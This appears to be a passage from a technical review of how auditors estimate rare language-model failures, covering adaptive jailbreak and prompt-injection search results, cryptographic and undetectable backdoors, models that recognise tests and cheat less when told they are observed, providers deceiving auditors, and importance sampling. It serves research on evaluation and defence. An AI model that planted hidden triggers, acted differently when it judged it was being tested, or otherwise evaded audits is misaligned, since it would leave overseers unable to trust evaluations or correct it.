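Few studies run different types of search on the same target. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, using the method they thought most likely to work against each. For one defence, which adds an optimized instruction to every prompt, they report results with and without gradients. The gradient-based search succeeded on 96 per cent of a set of harmful requests. A model they trained to write attacks, using rewards instead of gradients from the target, succeeded on 98 per cent.

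These figures are too close to 100 per cent to show which method is better, and the paper gives no query counts for them. The attacking model also had grey-box access, because its rewards depended partly on the target's token probabilities. The comparison still shows that gradients weren't needed to break this defence.

A more detailed comparison of human testers and automated search covers 29 scenarios, each pairing a defence with an agent, a model that carries out tasks using tools such as email. The attacks were prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The automated search used Gemini 2.5 Pro to propose inputs and could send up to 800 queries per scenario. The human testers took part in an online contest with more than 500 participants.

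The automated search succeeded in 69 per cent of the 29 scenarios. Three people attempted all of them. The best succeeded in 75 per cent, and the other two did worse than the search. In each scenario, at least one participant succeeded.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that people were also more efficient as a group, because the best participant needed as few as 50 queries. But this comparison doesn't count the queries that everyone else sent. If 200 people had sent 50 queries each, they would have sent 10,000 in total, compared with 800 for the search. The search also had only one run per scenario, while each member of the group made a separate attempt. The result is good evidence that the search missed failures that people could find, but it only weakly supports the claim that people need fewer queries.

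When the automated search succeeded, it usually needed few queries. The median was 13 queries for Gemini 2.5 Pro without an added defence and 58 for GPT-5 Mini. The highest median for any combination of model and defence was 110. These medians exclude scenarios where the search failed. For defences that use a separate program to detect attacks, the search also had access to that program's confidence score, which many real attackers would not have.

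### Graded feedback from text alone

Token probabilities may also matter less for text attacks than the theory suggests. Zhang and colleagues obtained a graded signal from a model's written replies alone and compared the resulting search with one that used token probabilities. The table gives the success rates of both searches on 56 prompt injections.

| Model | Before the search | With token probabilities | With text alone |
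|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 32.1% | 85.7% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 76.8% | 75.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 42.1% | 61.4% | 75.0% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 28.6% | Not available | 55.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26.8% | Not available | 62.5% |

For both versions of GPT-4o, the results of the text-only search and the search with token probabilities differed by a single prompt injection. The researchers also tried to get six models to answer 50 harmful requests, with a limit of 200 queries per request. Using text alone, they succeeded on at least 98 per cent of the requests for five of the models, with an average of 5 to 32 queries. For the sixth, Claude Sonnet 4, they succeeded on 40 per cent, with an average of 79 queries. On GPT-4.1 mini, the text-only search succeeded on 98 per cent of the requests, compared with 56 per cent for the search with token probabilities.

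These averages would probably be higher for an auditor starting from scratch. The searches began with prompts that earlier researchers had tailored to particular models, and the averages don't include the queries used to develop those prompts. For GPT-4 Turbo, the prompts already worked on 54 per cent of the requests before the search began.

Kaneko and Baldwin estimated that adding logits to the answer text cuts the number of queries about tenfold. But a probability-based search by Zhang and colleagues did badly on GPT-4.1 mini. They suggest this happened because the search aimed for a reply that opened by agreeing to the request, which may have triggered the model's defences. The two results can both be right, because the token probabilities an auditor gets from grey-box access help only if the score calculated from them measures progress towards the failure.

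An attack can succeed even when each query returns only one bit of information. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automated search by the UK AI Security Institute succeeded against a deployed safeguard with about 660,000 queries costing $330.

### Why a successful attack gives no failure rate

A successful attack proves that the failure probability p is above zero if the failing input can occur in use, but the lower limit it sets on p is usually tiny. For a failing input x, p must be at least D(x) · e(x), the chance that a user sends x multiplied by the chance that the model then fails. If users chose tokens at random from a vocabulary of 48,262, a particular 20-token string would occur about once in 5 × 10⁹³ prompts. Real users don't choose tokens at random, but an auditor rarely has a good estimate of how often they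 would send the exact text a search found.

The "attack success rate" in these studies is the share of tasks on which an attacker eventually succeeded within the query limit. The automated search in *The Attacker Moves Second* succeeded on 75 per cent of tasks against GPT-5 Mini without an added defence. This is not the share of individual attempts that succeeded, or the share of ordinary tasks on which the agent fails. A higher query limit or a better search could raise the figure without any change to the model.

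Counting every attempt doesn't solve the problem. In one part of the human contest, 9.3 per cent of submissions succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 23.8 per cent when a detector called PromptGuard protected it. The gap probably reflects differences between the two sets of submissions, rather than the detector making the model more than twice as vulnerable. The contest rewarded people for shortening successful prompts, so they had a reason to keep submitting variations on whatever already worked.

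For deliberate misuse, the effort needed to cause a failure may matter more than how often it happens by accident. The query count is a rough measure of that effort, provided it includes the work of developing the attack. If an attacker shares a successful prompt, others can use it without repeating the search, so the second success can take much less effort than the first.

False alarms are a bigger problem in a search than in a random sample, because a search for higher judge scores also moves towards inputs that the judge gets wrong. Nasr and colleagues found that one of their automated attacks had learned to raise its score in a way that revealed nothing about the defence, and they checked all their reported successes by hand.

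### What a failed search shows

Most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked had looked almost unbreakable in their developers' own tests. The new attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. The original tests had used fixed lists of known attacks, or automated searches that nobody had adapted to the defence. The same pattern appears in the results for four models without an added defence:

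| Model | Fixed test attack | Adaptive search | Median queries when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Llama-3.3-70B trained to resist injections | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

The extra training made Llama seven times safer on the fixed test, but the adaptive search still succeeded almost as often as before, although it needed more than twice as many queries. An auditor who used only the fixed test would have found no failures in GPT-5 Mini.

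A search that finds no failures sets no upper limit on p, unlike a random sample that contains none. It is evidence of safety only to the extent that the search was likely to find a failure if one existed. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has some failure. If the search had a 69 per cent chance of finding such a failure, finding nothing lowers the probability that one exists to about 24 per cent. If the search had only a 10 per cent chance, the probability falls to about 47 per cent.

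The auditor usually doesn't know how likely the search was to succeed. The 69 per cent figure comes from the 29 scenarios in which people had shown that a failure existed, so the search missed about nine of those failures. It may do worse on failures that neither people nor programs have found. An auditor can measure a search's chance of success by testing it on models with planted flaws, but those flaws may be easier or harder to find than real ones.

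Sending more queries may not help much. Nasr and colleagues report that most of their searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 of the 800 queries allowed. They expect several independent runs to do better than one long one, because results varied a lot between runs. If every run had an independent 69 per cent chance of success in each scenario, three runs would find 97 per cent of the failures. But if the search fails in the same nine scenarios every time, more runs would not help, and the auditor would need a different method or a human tester.

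## Failures that queries cannot be relied on to find

Suppose a model misbehaves when the prompt is one secret string and behaves exactly like a safe model on every other prompt. If there are N possible strings and the auditor has no reason to prefer any of them, each wrong guess rules out only one string. The search takes (N + 1)/2 queries on average, and the auditor must be ready to try 95 per cent of the strings to have a 95 per cent chance of finding the secret one.

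With a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, there are about 2.3 billion two-token strings, so an auditor who tries them one at a time needs 1.2 billion queries on average to find a two-token trigger. A three-token trigger takes 56 trillion. If the trigger works anywhere in a prompt, the auditor can test many strings at once, because a 1,000-token prompt contains 998 three-token strings. That reduces the average to about 56 billion queries, but adding a fourth token to the trigger would raise it above 56 trillion again.

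Gradients may not help the auditor. Suppose one part of the network counts how many of the three secret tokens are right, subtracts 2.5 and replaces any negative result with zero. Its output is 0.5 when all three are right and zero otherwise. Small changes to a prompt with fewer than three right tokens leave the output at zero, so the gradient is zero too. An auditor who can read the activations could look at the count instead, which rises with each right token. The designer can prevent this by storing only a scrambled version of the secret, as websites do with passwords. The network scrambles each prompt in the same way and compares the results, and the auditor has no practical way to recover the secret from the scrambled version.

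### What Srivastava's bounds establish

Srivastava turned this kind of argument into limits on how accurately an auditor can estimate the harm a model will do in use. Let p be the trigger's share of test queries and q its share of queries in real use. Let L be the difference in average harm between responses with and without the trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1. For an auditor who draws n queries from the test population, the average error in the worst case is at least:

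(qL/4) · (1 − p)ⁿ

The proof compares a safe model with one that has the trigger. With probability (1 − p)ⁿ, no test query contains the trigger, so the two models give the same answers. The auditor must then report the same estimate for both, although their true levels of harm differ by at least qL. If p is one in a million, q is 1 per cent, L is 1 and the auditor sends 100,000 queries, the bound is 0.0023, nearly a quarter of the true difference of 0.01.

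Another of the theorems lets the auditor choose each query in light of earlier answers. It uses the randomly scattered trigger described earlier, which n queries find with probability at most np. The resulting bound on the error is:

(pL/4) · (1 − np)

In the same example, the bound is about 0.0000002. An auditor who reported zero harm without sending any queries would be off by only one in a million on average. The bound is so small because a randomly scattered trigger has an expected share of p in every population, including real use. The theorem therefore shows that searching can't reliably find such a trigger, but not that a failure can be rare in every test an auditor might choose and still be common in use.

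Srivastava needs cryptography for that. Each input has two parts, x and y, and the model misbehaves when f(y) = x, where f is a function that is hard to reverse without a secret key. Someone with the key can calculate a matching y for any x, so every query in real use can contain the trigger. If both parts are random 128-bit numbers, only about one in 3 × 10³⁸ test queries contains the trigger. The auditor must also be unable to calculate f, or they could pick any y, calculate f(y) and submit the pair. An auditor with the weights might do this by finding f inside the model and running it.

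The proof also has a gap, because a function can be hard to reverse and still have some outputs that are easy to guess. RSA, a standard function of this kind, turns 1 into 1 for every key, so the pair (1, 1) would set off the trigger. Digital signatures avoid this problem, and earlier work on backdoors used them.

Srivastava contrasts these limits with what a white-box auditor can do using a probe, a detector that reads the model's internals and reports whether the trigger is active. Let γ be the share of triggers the probe catches minus its false-alarm rate. According to the theorem, the auditor can estimate the harm to within r, with a chance η of a larger error, by using this many samples from real use and as many again from the test population:

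n = 18 · ln(12/η) / (γ²r²)

With a perfect probe, n is about 990,000 for an estimate that is accurate to within one percentage point, with a 5 per cent chance of error. But this auditor has samples from real use, which the black-box auditor did not have. A black-box auditor with the same samples could average the harm of the responses, and by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, about 18,000 samples would be enough. The theorem is therefore no evidence that access to the weights saves queries.

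The correction for the probe's mistakes is also wrong. Suppose the probe is right 90 per cent of the time, 10 per cent of inputs contain the trigger, and the model is harmful on exactly the inputs that contain the trigger. The correction puts the rate of harm on triggered inputs at 56 per cent instead of 100.

### Undetectable backdoors

A backdoor is a trigger planted deliberately. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few digits.

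Their most general construction can add such a backdoor to any classifier. It uses a digital signature scheme, in which a secret key produces signatures and a public key checks them. The altered classifier treats one part of each input as a message and another as its signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives whatever output the company wants, and otherwise it works normally. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, an auditor with feasible computing time has only a negligible chance of finding any input on which the altered classifier differs from the original.

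This remains true if the auditor has the weights, because they contain only the public key. Seeing other people's altered applications doesn't help the auditor produce a new one either. However, an auditor with the weights may notice that the classifier contains a signature checker, which the researchers made no attempt to hide. The auditor would then know that a backdoor exists but be unable to trigger it.

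Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that some backdoors are undetectable even to an auditor who has all the weights and the training data. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer of random, untrained weights. The company replaces the random numbers with ones that contain a hidden pattern, and telling the two apart would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. The same change activates the backdoor on every input, so anyone who sees one altered input next to the original can copy the change and use the backdoor themselves.

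Later work extended white-box undetectability to other networks, but each result depends on special conditions. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) uses obfuscation, a cryptographic way of making a program unreadable without changing what it does. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that this type of obfuscation is still impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that, for a class of deep networks, even unlimited computing power would barely help an auditor detect the backdoor.

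| Construction | Models covered | Can an auditor with the weights detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Digital signatures (2022) | Any classifier | Possibly, but they can't find a triggering input |
| Altered random numbers (2022) | One hidden layer with random, untrained weights | No |
| Obfuscation (2024) | Networks and language models that contain obfuscated circuits | No |
| Altered random first layer (2026) | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and limits on the later layers | No |

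An undetectable backdoor isn't always useful. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, people without the key could do more to mislead one of the 2022 random-weight networks than the backdoor's owner could. Their own backdoor does give its owner a large advantage, but it makes the model treat two very different inputs as almost identical rather than triggering arbitrary harmful behaviour. It also relies on a fixed random first layer, which language models don't normally have.

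*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes earlier work that built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the standard design for language models. As with the signature scheme, an auditor who has the weights can't feasibly find the trigger but may be able to tell that something is there.

Fine-tuning doesn't necessarily remove a backdoor. The 2022 paper shows how to rewrite any network, with one extra layer, so that further training by gradient descent doesn't change it. An auditor with fine-tuning access would at least notice that the training had no effect.

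### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) present a defence that works without detecting the backdoor and needs only black-box access. They compare it to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see.

It builds on an old technique for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers, keeping only the last ten digits, but gives wrong answers on a random 15 per cent of inputs. To calculate 3 + 4, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for 3 + u and 4 − u, and then asks it to add the two results. The u cancels out, so the answer should be 7. All three answers are right about 61 per cent of the time, and a majority vote over 101 repetitions gives the correct sum about 99 per cent of the time. Corrupting the answer to 3 + 4 doesn't help an attacker, because the user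 never asks for that sum directly.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that similar methods work for machine-learning models when the correct answers follow certain patterns, such as being close to a linear or polynomial function of the input. This assumption is about the correct answers, so it holds whatever the model's developer has done. A more familiar defence averages the model's outputs over small random changes to an input, but an attacker can defeat it by corrupting the outputs for all nearby inputs. The new methods instead query points spread over the whole population, where most of the model's answers must be right if it is accurate overall.

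Correct responses to chatbot prompts have no known pattern of this kind. Even where the method works, it protects users but does not show an auditor how often the original model fails.

### Models that recognise tests

If a model can tell tests from real use, the absence of a test can itself be the trigger, which is then missing from most of the auditor's queries but present in almost all of the users'. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts and asked them to separate tests from real conversations. Depending on the model, a random test was rated as more test-like than a random real conversation 76 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The newest model from each of the three American companies in the study did better than its predecessors. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow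 (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to near the American level within months.

If a model recognises some test queries but not all, the test is less informative but still useful. Suppose a model never misbehaves on queries it classifies as tests and fails at the same rate on all others. If it classifies 80 per cent of test queries and 5 per cent of real ones as tests, it fails 4.75 times as often in use as in the test. The rule-of-three limit on its failure rate in use then rises from 3/n to about 14/n, so an auditor needs about 14 million clean queries instead of three million to support a limit of one in a million.

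Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does, and when it does, the model can look worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use at OpenAI, on long tasks where they came across warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six did worse in the tests. Telling the models that they were being tested made no significant difference, but telling them the test's correct purpose or a false one moved their results substantially, in opposite directions.

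An informal experiment with an Anthropic model gave a different result. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line reduced cheating only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took a couple of days, this comparison used one environment, and peralice calls the findings tentative. Even so, an auditor can't assume that a result from one company's models, or from an earlier version, applies to the model under test.

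Access to a model's internals may help measure the problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that simple detectors trained on activations could separate test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models it studied. Anthropic has used internal readings to look for cases in which awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. It found them in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). But the company said little about whether those choices made the model look safer, or by how much, so an outsider can't use the figure to correct a measured failure rate.

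A researcher who can change a model's activations can also test what the model does when it no longer recognises the test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes such an experiment on a model trained to behave differently under test. Adjusting its activations made it behave in the test as it did with real users. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding awareness reduced it.

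*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that an evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of an Anthropic model because the model appeared to recognise the tests. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* names Apollo Research as an evaluator that could not produce meaningful results for this reason. Apollo Research (2026) now argues that outside evaluators need white-box access.

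### Providers that treat auditors differently

A provider can also answer the auditor's queries with a different model from the one its users get. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that an auditor whose only source of answers is an interface the provider controls cannot detect any manipulation that meets the required standard. Passing such an audit therefore doesn't show that the model users get meets the standard.

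Providers can deceive an auditor without a second model if they know what the auditor will ask. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements in its public ad library, ran the same searches itself and deleted what it found.

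Godinot and colleagues calculate how few answers a provider would have to change to pass a fairness audit. Suppose an auditor sends 400 queries, 200 for each of two groups of people, and compares how often each group gets a favourable decision. A provider that exceeds the permitted gap by one percentage point can hide the excess by changing two answers. An audit of this size couldn't reliably measure such a small excess, because chance alone typically shifts the gap by up to five points. But hiding an excess of ten points would take only 20 changes.

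The auditor can mix in some queries, called canaries, whose true answers they already know, for example from using the public service. If the provider changes m of the n answers and can't recognise the k canaries, the chance of catching it is:

1 − (1 − m/n)ᵏ

With 50 canaries among the 400 queries, the auditor has a 92 per cent chance of detecting tampering if the provider changes 20 answers, but only a 22 per cent chance if it changes two. Godinot and colleagues propose making the provider answer a much larger set of queries and using cryptography to hide which answers the auditor reads. The provider then has to falsify many more answers to be confident of passing. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) relies instead on the auditor's private knowledge of what the answers should be. Both approaches assume an honest auditor, while *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026)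 considers providers that collude with an auditor.

*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) concludes that a provider with a large enough model can always game a black-box audit without losing much accuracy, and that regulators should have more than black-box access. But an auditor who receives the weights still has to check that users get the same model. The auditor can send the same queries to the received model and the public one and compare the answers, sampling repeatedly if the answers are random. If the two models clearly differ on one query in 100, 300 comparisons give a 95 per cent chance of noticing. If they differ on one in a million, the auditor needs three million comparisons, the same number needed to find an equally rare failure by random sampling.

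### How much structure real failures have

The proofs about hidden triggers describe models designed to defeat auditors. Srivastava states that the bounds don't imply that ordinary trained models contain such triggers. A further result is supposed to cover models that give some sign of the trigger on other inputs, but its statement assumes that they give none. The attack experiments showed that ordinary image classifiers do give such signs.

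There is also reason to doubt that ordinary training could produce a cryptographic trigger. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies attackers who plant a trigger by adding labelled examples to the training data. An auditor with equally many examples could run the same training and learn to recognise any trigger the model learned, so this attack cannot plant a trigger that is too complex for such an auditor to learn.

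Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the trigger depended on a single secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the auditor's rose together as they got more examples. When the trigger depended on a key that made learning it a hard cryptographic problem, neither did better than chance. The result doesn't cover attackers who write the trigger directly into the weights or tamper with the random numbers used in training, as in the 2022 constructions.

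The auditor in this argument already has examples of the trigger at work, and the main proof doesn't use the audited model's weights. A model can easily learn a three-token password, and an auditor who has seen it used can learn it just as easily. Without such examples or other evidence, an auditor may still need 56 trillion queries on average to find it. Kaneko acknowledges that white-box access doesn't by itself supply representative examples, and that in practice they come from attempts to break the model or from investigations after a failure. Accidental failures are more likely to leave such examples, because they don't usually depend on one exact string and nobody is trying to hide them.

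## Estimating rare failures from inside the model

An auditor who has a model's weights can change the model so that a rare failure becomes common, count the failures, and then correct for the change. Statisticians call this importance sampling and have used it for decades. Researchers have also tried to estimate failure probabilities from the activations that random inputs produce, and from the weights without running the model.

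### Importance sampling

Suppose a request gets a harmful answer once in 10,000 responses, so its elicitation probability is 10⁻⁴. In 500 responses, an auditor can expect 0.05 failures and has a 95 per cent chance of seeing none. Importance sampling draws the responses from a different model, called the proposal, which fails more often. Let P(y) be the chance that the audited model gives response y, let Q(y) be the chance that the proposal gives it, and let h(y) be 1 if y is a failure and 0 if not. The estimate from n responses is:

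(1/n) · Σ h(yᵢ) · P(yᵢ)/Q(yᵢ)

The ratio P/Q is the response's weight. It makes the estimate right on average, provided the proposal can produce every failing response that the audited model can. If the proposal never produces some kind of failure, the estimate omits that kind, however many samples the auditor takes.

If a proposal fails 10 per cent of the time and is exactly 1,000 times as likely as the audited model to produce each failing response, each failure has a weight of 10⁻³. In 500 responses, the auditor sees about 50 failures and estimates a failure rate of 50 × 10⁻³ / 500, or 10⁻⁴, with a relative error of about 13 per cent. Ordinary sampling would take about 555,000 responses to reach the same relative error.

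A perfect proposal would produce only failures, in the same proportions as the audited model. Every weight would then equal the elicitation probability, so one response would be enough to determine it. But the auditor would already need to know that probability to build the proposal.

Much of the saving is lost when the weights are very unequal. Suppose the proposal still fails 10 per cent of the time, but one in 100 of its failures is of a kind that accounts for half of the audited model's failures. These failures have a weight of 0.05, and the others have a weight of about 0.0005. The estimate is still right on average, but 61 per cent of samples of 500 responses contain none of the heavily weighted failures. The estimate is then about half the true value, and the auditor can't tell this from the sample, which contains about 50 failures with identical weights. The overall relative error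 is 71 per cent, and reducing it to 13 per cent takes about 14,000 responses.

Language models are prone to this problem because the weight of a response is the product of the probability ratios of its tokens. If the audited model gives each token a probability only 5 per cent higher than the proposal does, a 200-token response has a weight of 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. A useful proposal has to fail much more often than the audited model while keeping its token probabilities close to that model's.

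### Harmful responses from five open models

Angell and colleagues tested importance sampling on five open models, the largest with about 14 billion parameters. For comparison, they used 10,000 ordinary responses from each model to each of 313 harmful requests. Phi-4 gave at least one harmful answer to 27.1 per cent of the requests, Llama-3.1-8B to 74.0 per cent, and Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model, to 99.5 per cent.

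Each proposal was a copy of the audited model with its activations altered to make it refuse less often. A stronger alteration produced more harmful responses but made the weights more unequal, so the researchers used a tenth of the requests to choose the strength that gave the most reliable estimates. They could also blend the proposal's token probabilities with the audited model's, or switch to the audited model partway through a response, which made the ratio 1 for every remaining token.

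The method needs access to the model's activations and the exact probability of every response under both models. An auditor with the weights could get both. Angell and colleagues suggest that a future version might need only output probabilities and control over how the model's response begins, but they haven't tested one.

With 500 to 1,000 responses per request, the method's estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary responses, so the researchers claim it needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples. That factor is the ratio of the two sample sizes, so the comparison could not have shown a larger saving. The factor also excludes the responses used to choose the proposal.

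The comparison is most convincing for probabilities of about one in 1,000 or higher. A failure with a probability of one in 10,000 occurs on average once in 10,000 responses. If it occurs once, the 95 per cent interval for its probability is about 0.025 to 5.6 in 10,000, which is so wide that almost any estimate would fall inside it. The researchers also excluded requests whose ordinary responses contained no failure, which removes cases where importance sampling might have greatly overestimated the probability.

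Estimates below 10⁻⁴ are hard to check. For one request to Phi-4, the method estimated a failure probability of 5 × 10⁻¹², and at that rate an auditor would need about 200 billion ordinary responses to expect a single failure. The method still appears to detect failures that ordinary sampling misses, because 500 importance samples gave a non-zero estimate for more requests than 1,000 ordinary samples did.

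Angell and colleagues also estimated how often two of the models flattered the user or invented facts when asked leading but harmless questions, using 20 questions for each behaviour. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer behaviour.

Rewording a request can change the estimated probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. The researchers had another model reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get round the models' safety training. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate rose from about one in a million to 19 per cent. The highest of 25 uncertain estimates tends to be too high, so the researchers checked the result by ordinary sampling, with 100 responses to each of 100 requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11 per cent of the original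 requests and to 61 per cent of the worst rewordings.

An accurate estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how often users will see the failure. Angell and colleagues used 30 per cent of the 7,725 rewordings to predict the highest probability of harm among the rest, and the predictions were close. But they divided the rewordings at random, so both groups would have included versions of the same requests. Predicting results for new requests would be harder. Estimates for single wordings could also replace the fixed harmful sentences that Jones and colleagues used in most of their forecasts.

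Importance sampling estimates how often the judge would flag the audited model's responses, including false alarms, so it doesn't correct the judge's mistakes. The experiments covered only single replies from models that don't reason before answering. The formula extends to longer outputs, but the weights can diverge more as the number of tokens grows.

### Rare inputs and low-probability estimation

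Angell and colleagues study rare outputs from a fixed request. Wu and Hilton had earlier studied rare inputs. They introduced "low-probability estimation" for language models, the task of estimating how often a model's output has a precisely defined property when the property is too rare to measure by ordinary sampling. Both worked at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that develops mathematical methods for making AI safe.

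Their models had one, two or four layers. They used eight kinds of random input, including strings of hexadecimal characters and random English words, and drew every token independently. To represent a failure, they chose a particular next token and asked how often the model would rank it first. They measured the true probabilities by running each model 4.3 billion times per kind of input. They then chose tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could run the model about 65,000 times. In an ordinary sample of that size, even the most common of these outputs would appear only 0.66 times on average.

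Two of the methods searched for inputs using importance sampling. They used gradients to work out which input tokens would raise the chosen output's logit, sampled those tokens more often and weighted the results to correct for this. One method treated each position separately. The other changed one token at a time in a random walk, so it could find combinations of tokens that raise the logit together.

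Another method recombined activations instead of searching for inputs. Suppose an output occurs only when two parts of the model's final activations are both unusually high, and each part is that high for one input in 1,000. If the parts are independent, both are high for one input in a million. A sample of 10,000 inputs will probably contain no such case, but it will contain about ten inputs with a high first part and ten with a high second part. Pairing every first part with every second part gives 100 million combinations. Both parts are high in about 100 of them, which gives the correct estimate of one in a million.

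The method can form 4.3 billion combinations of the two parts from 65,000 inputs. If the output depends equally on both parts, Wu and Hilton calculate that about 1/√p inputs are enough, or 32,000 for a one-in-a-billion output. If it depends on only one part, combining them doesn't reduce the number of inputs needed. The estimate will be wrong if the parts aren't independent. Even with many more inputs, the method remained less accurate than the searches, which suggests that the main problem was the assumption of independence.

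On the four-layer model, the random walk's estimates were typically off by a factor of about 5, compared with 9 for recombination and 14 for the best single guess applied to all outputs. But these figures include a correction that an auditor couldn't make. Many of the original estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton used the known probabilities to fit a curve that turned the zeros into small positive numbers.

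Wu and Hilton expected that it would sometimes be possible to estimate the probability of a failure without being able to find an input that causes it. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, which is a scrambled 256-bit version of it. Nobody can practically find an input that produces a given hash, but hashes behave like random numbers, so the probability of any one hash is about 1 in 2²⁵⁶. An auditor who recognised a scrambling function inside a hidden trigger could similarly estimate how often random prompts would set it off, without finding one that does.

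### Splitting in activation space

Estimates of zero matter more when no fitted curve corrects them. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the test on the same three models and scored the estimates without the curve. For the rarest outputs, both searches often found no input that produced the output, so they estimated its probability as zero. Recombination never gave an estimate of zero, but it usually overestimated, especially for the rarest outputs.

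Parulekar and Liu also introduced a method that works like subset simulation but changes the model's final activations instead of its inputs. The severity score is the chosen output's logit minus the highest other logit. Each round keeps the highest-scoring 40 per cent of 2,000 sets of activations, so estimating a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 rounds. Each round uses 900 small random steps.

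Activations are easier to search than text because they can change by arbitrarily small amounts. But the method needs a formula for how likely each set of activations is, and nobody knows the true one. Parulekar and Liu used a distribution that makes extreme values more common than a normal distribution does. In a test on 12 outputs for hexadecimal inputs, one estimate was at least 1,000 times too low, compared with 11 when they used a normal distribution. The method may also reach some activations that no real input produces.

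Splitting was less biased than recombination, but its errors varied more from one output to another. Depending on the model and kind of input, the standard deviation of its errors ranged from 0.7 to 3.1 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.6 to 1.8 for recombination. Repeated runs for the same output gave almost identical results, so agreement between runs isn't evidence that an estimate is accurate.

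Which method is better depends on how harmful it is to underestimate. Parulekar and Liu scored the estimates under several rules. One penalizes a tenfold overestimate and a tenfold underestimate equally. Another penalizes a thousandfold underestimate up to about 170 times as heavily as a thousandfold overestimate. The table shows the average penalties under these two rules, where lower is better.

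| Rule | Layers | Search by position | Random-walk search | Recombination | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal penalties | 1 | 225 | 456 | 67 | 17 |
| Equal penalties | 2 | 443 | 453 | 54 | 51 |
| Equal penalties | 4 | 707 | 380 | 47 | 28 |
| Underestimates cost more | 1 | 83,800 | 312,000 | 8 | 670 |
| Underestimates cost more | 2 | 338,000 | 285,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| Underestimates cost more | 4 | 538,000 | 279,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

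Splitting does best under the first rule, though it barely beats recombination on the two-layer model. Recombination does best under the second because most of its errors are overestimates. An auditor who wants to avoid certifying a dangerous model might therefore prefer it, but its estimates aren't safe upper limits. Under the second rule, the penalty for an overestimate is at most about 20 for the probabilities in this test, so an average penalty of 2,017 must include some severe underestimates.

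Both activation methods beat both searches in every row, while Wu and Hilton had found the opposite. The fitted curve had hidden much of the error caused by estimates of zero. Parulekar and Liu also fixed an error in the published code for recombination, which improved that method's results. Their comparison is closer to an auditor's situation, because an auditor doesn't know the true probabilities and can't fit a curve to them.

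Splitting also takes 800 to 1,000 times as much computation as recombination. Based on the published figures for the two-layer model, one estimate takes about as much computation as eight million ordinary runs. That many random inputs would produce about 80 cases of a one-in-100,000 output, enough to estimate its probability with a relative error of about 11 per cent, and about eight cases of a one-in-a-million output, for an error of about 35 per cent. Splitting can therefore save computation only for outputs rarer than about one in a million. It should compare better with random sampling on large models, because it repeats only the last step of the model's calculation, while an ordinary run goes through every layer.

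### Estimating from the weights without sampling

In simple cases, an auditor can calculate a failure probability directly from the weights. Suppose a network adds 0.6 times one input to 0.8 times another, and the inputs are independent and each follow a standard normal distribution. The sum is also standard normal, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. The chance that it exceeds 6 is therefore about one in a billion, and calculating this takes no longer than calculating the chance that it exceeds 1. Estimating the same probability by random sampling would take billions of inputs.

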